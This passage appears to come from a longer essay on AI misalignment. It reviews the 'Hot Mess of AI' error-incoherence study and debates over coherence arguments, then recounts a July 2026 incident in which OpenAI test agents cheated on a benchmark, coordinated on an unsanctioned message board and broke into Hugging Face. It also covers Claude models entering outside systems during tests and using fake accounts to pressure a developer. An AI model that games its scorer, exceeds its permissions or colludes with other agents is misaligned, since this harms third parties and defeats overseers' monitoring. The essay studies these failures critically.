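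Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The rankers disagreed widely about coherence, and he acknowledged that people may mistake behaviour they don't understand for incoherence. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the pseudonymous writer gwern made the more basic objection that coherence doesn't matter to the victim if the difference in power is large enough. People may well be less coherent than amoebae, gwern argued, but they kill amoebae all the time with bleach, often without noticing.

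Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Then:

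error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 or 13 equally often averages 10, so it has no bias, all its error is variance, and its error incoherence is 1. Both models have a mean squared error of 9.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Error incoherence |
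|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 or 13, equally often | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 13 once in a hundred times, otherwise 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0891 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, though other versions gave much the same pattern. They read a low score as a sign that a system consistently pursues the wrong objective, and a high score as a sign of an industrial accident.

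### What the models of summer 2025 did

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all since superseded. They answered questions from GPQA, a hard science test, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench, where automatic tests check each repair, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being shut down. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per task.

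The clearest result is that errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found this pattern for every model and kind of task. In the software task, incoherence rose with the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this pattern, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was markedly more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked one open-ended question about being disconnected.

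By contrast, instructing a model to reason for longer raised accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent that acts in the world can rarely do this. For example, an agent treating water can't dose the same water 32 times and average the results.

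The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. At a given length of reasoning on GPQA, small and large Qwen3 models were almost equally incoherent. The researchers also trained tiny models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

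In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues say that how incoherent a model's errors are does not vary consistently with its intelligence. They still conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals the AI was not trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

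### The critics and Sohl-Dickstein's reply

RobertM, a LessWrong writer, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that consistent error need not come from a wrong goal. The smallest models in the imitation experiment missed the target because they were too weak to follow the path, not because they had a different goal. The waterworks case is a clearer example. If investigators reran the night with slime on the sensor, the well-meaning agent would cut the dose every time, so its error incoherence would be 0.

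The opposite mistake, treating a wrong goal as inconsistency, can also happen. An agent may pursue a wrong goal by varied means. This matters less if researchers score only the final outcome, since people in the town get too little chlorine whichever method the agent uses. But the formula also counts success on some runs as inconsistency. In the last row of the table, the model's mistakes are all the same, yet it scores 0.99 because it is usually right. An agent that sabotaged one run in a hundred, always in the same way and for the same purpose, would get the same score.

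RobertM also pointed out that the measure is a ratio, so a very capable system might make few errors of either kind and still score close to 1. Such a score is little evidence of whether the remaining errors are dangerous. He thought that, on balance, the evidence on model size went against the paper's emphasis. In Google's Gemma 3 models, error incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

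The result on reasoning length has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. Comparing attempts at the same question removes most of the effect of difficulty. Another critic suggested, however, that on some questions a long argument can make more wrong answers plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern would come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

One of the paper's authors conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for the paper's measure of whether errors agree across repeated attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated the lessons for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post but defended the research. He replied that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors, that errors reliably become less consistent as tasks get longer, and that smarter models will be given longer tasks.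 He argued that a model with high variance and low bias would be preferable because its bad behaviour would be less likely to add up across copies or over time. The measure would still detect a deceptive schemer, he said, because such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. He also argued that measured trends have often carried over from small systems to large ones, and said he trusts them more than thought experiments.

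He is right that the thought experiments have produced few numbers. His answer about schemers is weaker, because a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test makes no errors to decompose. All the measured tasks also had a known right answer. The paper is therefore decent evidence about how 2025 models failed at long tasks with clear targets, but much weaker evidence about systems with hidden goals.

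### Whether greater capability makes failures more purposeful

Long before these measurements, some alignment researchers had argued on theoretical grounds that capable systems would become consistent. Gustafsson (2022) explains the reasoning in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose a professor prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. If the professor has A, they will pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor then has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. Such arguments aim to show that a rational agent must have preferences that fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and must choose the option with the highest expected utility.

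In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a sufficiently capable AI should have got rid of them and would then look like an agent with a definite goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that inconsistent preferences waste resources. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that the money-pump arguments for it prove nothing without substantive assumptions about how agents choose, and that at least one crucial assumption is probably false.

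Shah disputes the second step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that ranks that history above all others. An agent at the waterworks that turned the valves at random would count as perfectly coherent if its utility function favoured exactly those turns. Coherence alone therefore does not imply the worrying kind of goal-directed behaviour. Shah has granted that coherence does constrain behaviour if one specifies what a system would do in every possible situation, but he maintains that the argument needs further assumptions about the world or the system's preferences before it implies any danger.

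Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments may still give an agent reason to avoid behaviour they don't rule out. An agent that keeps spending resources to go in circles has a reason to change, even if no theorem requires it to. Its developers also have a reason to change it, which seems to me the more persuasive argument because it doesn't depend on the agent's preferences.

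Companies train AI systems to finish jobs, not for raw intelligence, and one commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's survey pointed out that a system that keeps undermining its own work will lose out to one that doesn't. Sohl-Dickstein had similarly allowed that a system can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent, provided its raw ability grows faster than its coherence falls.

This pressure makes systems better at pursuing goals but does not determine whose goals they pursue. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. They argue that the world corrects false beliefs and bad plans whatever an agent wants, because bridges built on bad physics fall down. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that earned full marks in training. When a system becomes able to act in situations far from its training, its skills should therefore carry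 over, but the intended goal may not. Like Christiano, they use the example of human evolution, in which humans' skills carried over well enough to get them to the moon, but the goal evolution selected for did not carry over.

The CoinRun experiment is a small example of this claim. It also counters one of Sohl-Dickstein's replies, that a model trained to make no errors would be a perfect optimiser and perfectly aligned with its training goal. The agent reliably reached the coin in training but had still learned the wrong goal, which became visible only when researchers moved the coin.

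*The Hot Mess of AI* provides some evidence against the idea that models gain skills faster than they learn the right goals. If they did, a capable model's failures should mostly be consistent, because it would be skilled enough to pursue its wrong goal reliably. Instead, failures on long tasks were erratic, and the tiny models learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. But the tiny models had an unambiguous target to learn from, which Soares and Yudkowsky expect AI training to lack.

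The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about large models from small experiments. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he notes that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple systems, such as an agent that Langosco and colleagues rewarded for opening chests but that learned to hoard keys. A language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and Thorstad expects broader training to make such errors rarer, as it does in people. The success of slightly more varied training in CoinRun supports this expectation. A model's ability to explain the mistake is weaker evidence because, as Ngo warned, a model that can describe what people want may still do something else.

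Hägele and colleagues say their forecast may not hold when developers reward the wrong thing. They divide bias into two parts: how far a model departs from what its training rewarded, and how far the reward departed from what the developers wanted. Greater capability can shrink the first part, along with the variance, but not the second. They therefore worry that consistent failure will come to dominate in such cases as models improve. They believe their own test tasks had no meaningful gap between what was rewarded and what was wanted.

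## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. They obtained limited internal data and four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, so the harm was small compared with the military cases. But the attack is a well-documented example of the situation that worried Hägele and colleagues, in which developers reward something other than what they want.

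### Reward hacking and Russell's argument

Researchers knew about reward hacking long before 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an example from about a decade earlier, an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself was wrong, and the agent learned to maximise it.

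The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers a misspecified objective the root danger of advanced AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that researchers have mostly built machines to optimise an objective that people fix in advance. Nobody can write down everything people care about, and a machine that optimises an incomplete objective may sacrifice whatever is missing from it. Russell compares this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because they find more extreme ways to reach their objectives. A capable machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach its objective when it is off.

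Russell proposes building a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, but which starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would ask before doing anything drastic. It would also let people switch it off, because if they want to, that is evidence that it was about to do something they would dislike.

The argument applies most directly to a machine that optimises an explicit objective. Language models don't quite fit that description, because developers reward them for many different tasks and, as Christiano noted, what a system ends up trying to do may differ from what its training rewarded. So the argument also needs evidence that flawed rewards in training lead to flawed aims later, and OpenAI's inquiry provides some.

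### What OpenAI found in its own records

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task specifies a weakness that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI concluded that its agents were looking for solutions elsewhere instead of trying to retrieve the data as intended.

To find out why, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training, including the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release had driven most of the attack. Cheating had become more common during the training runs that produced that model, and some of it had earned rewards. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to make a post show a particular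 time, but its interface had no way to set one. It exceeded its permissions to change the time and received a reward for that too.

OpenAI says it fixes the vast majority of the reward hacks it observes, but that they can be hard to distinguish from the clever shortcuts users often want. It says the rewards "may have contributed" to the attack, which is appropriately cautious. A rise in cheating during training fits the explanation, but a stronger test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaved better.

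The difficulty of the test also played a part. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the attack. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Hägele and colleagues had found that longer reasoning was associated with more erratic errors, but in this attack it was associated with more persistent cheating.

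After the attack, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises systems it isn't authorized to access. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company tends to confuse treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. The objection has some force, because a model that behaves well only under certain instructions may still have the same tendencies without them. Even a very low rate might not have been enough to prevent the attack, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and once one of them found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds followed within hours.

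### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack.

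The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents expressed as they joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned getting access to or information about the scorer, the program that marks the test. Eighty-nine mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 mentioned getting credentials or infrastructure that agents could share, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. Most gave several reasons, but the scorer was the main one for around 60 percent.

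The agents were interested in the scorer partly because of a mistake. Most had already got the correct answer to their task by cheating. They had read in the published description of ExploitGym that an answer counts only if the agent finds it through the intended weakness, so they believed the scorer would reject theirs. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an answer was found, so they could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

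The agents knew what OpenAI wanted. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, but this seldom stopped them. One agent acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. During the break-in, another agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a fellow agent vetoed this as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

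They also found that agents very often tried to deceive the automated scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The clearest exceptions were misleading descriptions of malicious material that agents placed on Hugging Face. That rarity is relevant to the more alarming interpretations, since a system plotting against its developers would presumably hide from them.

However, this finding is about what the agents wrote down, and the inquiry had serious limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Copies of it had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They could not run the experimental model that had led the attack, and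 nearly all their data came from a single week, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say the text notes any other removal that mattered to their conclusions.

The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called the team "way too small" and its remit far too narrow. In July, METR had called for independent inquiries into the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under its proposal, investigators could run the models, search the training data and, ideally, retrain models with parts of the data removed.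 Nobody outside OpenAI has investigated the Hugging Face attack in this way, so the link between rewarded cheating and the attack rests on the company's own analysis.

### Goal failure, competence failure and failure by the operator

The decision to attack was a goal failure. The agents tried to pass the test by means that OpenAI did not want. They knew this, so the attack counts as misalignment even under Google DeepMind's narrower definition. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. When so many copies make the same error, it looks more like bias than variance, but the agents were influencing one another, so these were not independent attempts.

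Reward hacking does not explain all of the agents' behavior. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task to gain information for the others, which would be odd if they cared only about their own scores. OpenAI thinks the cooperation began in training, where it gave agents a tool for working together and teamwork helped them, and that they kept cooperating in tests where they were supposed to work alone. If OpenAI is right, the cooperation is closer to CoinRun than to the boat race, because the company did want teamwork in the original setting.

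The agents' false belief about the scorer was a failure of competence, but it mattered mainly because they had the wrong goal. An agent trying to do the task as intended would have had little use for the scorer's code, whatever it believed about the marking. These agents were trying to pass by any available route, and they didn't know a fact that would have let them pass immediately. If they had known it, they would have handed in their answers and had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. More competence would have prevented the visible harm but left the wrong goal in place. OpenAI would then have recorded excellent results, and might not have noticed that the agents had cheated.

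It was a reasonable mistake, too. The agents' instructions, as well as the published description, told them that other approaches would fail.

Another case is harder to classify. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The first agent may have misjudged who was entitled to give permission, which would be a competence failure, or it may have given little weight to the limit it had just identified. OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which could help in either case.

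The rest was OpenAI's failure as the operator. It gave its agents tasks that no model had solved, some of them probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators estimate 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, partly on purpose, to measure the models' full abilities. But it had not extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

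Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing two days later, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. As at Minab, the people making the decision lacked important information that someone else had.

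Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July.

### Outlier, felony or normal accident

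OpenAI's report describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents happened to coincide. That combination may well be rare, but its individual elements were not. OpenAI's records show agents cheating and exchanging unauthorised messages in training from May onwards. In the same month, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI's accompanying post calls the attack a "warning shot", which suggests the company expects more like it.

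Nate Soares of MIRI called the attack "GPT's first felony", as quoted in FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The phrase implies that the system acted on purpose, which fits the agents' own reasoning. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went further in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), calling the findings even more "exactly what has been predicted" than he had thought possible. Alignment researchers have long predicted that systems with very different goals would all seek access and resources as means to those goals, and two thirds of the sampled agents aimed to get credentials or infrastructure. But their goal, passing a test, was much more modest than the goals in the catastrophic predictions. The agents also got in each other's way and showed little sign of hiding from people or of planning anything beyond the test.

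FAI, an American think tank, compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it disabled about a tenth of the machines online. The shock led to the first dedicated team for responding to computer emergencies. FAI concludes that such accidents are inevitable in complex systems and that people should treat them as a gift when they can learn from them. It knowingly departs from Perrow, who argued that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. An accident can also be a crime, since a jury convicted the student of a felony although he had not meant to do any damage.

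The comparison is useful for thinking about how institutions respond but explains the attack less well. OpenAI had weeks to intervene, so the process was not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The worm spread by methods its author had built in, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for new weaknesses and changed their plans when something failed. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick much more easily than how often a determined intruder will find a gap.

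The programmer Simon Willison (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation in a comment published before OpenAI's report. He suspected that training on automatically checked rewards was the key to what went wrong. The July attack happened during testing, but the model had earlier been through training in which agents used message boards and gained internet access, so Willison was at least partly right. Sceptics of misaligned superintelligence can argue that the system had been rewarded for getting results by any route and did so again, and that the precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as limited access and continuous monitoring, were missing or inadequate.

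This is a good account of how the attack happened, but the attack was still a goal failure. Russell would describe the mechanism in nearly the same way. He and the sceptics disagree about whether ordinary precautions will still work on more capable systems. Such precautions probably would have worked in this case, partly because the agents openly wrote down what they were doing.

### Similar incidents and METR's review of Anthropic

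Meta made an admission similar to OpenAI's, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, one more than the company first announced, in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests after they were wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, which gives some support to the view that such events are rare. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this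 was because training had improved or because the models recognised that they were being tested.

In the autumn, METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers its models as of mid-July. One part is about the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

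Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called its evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.
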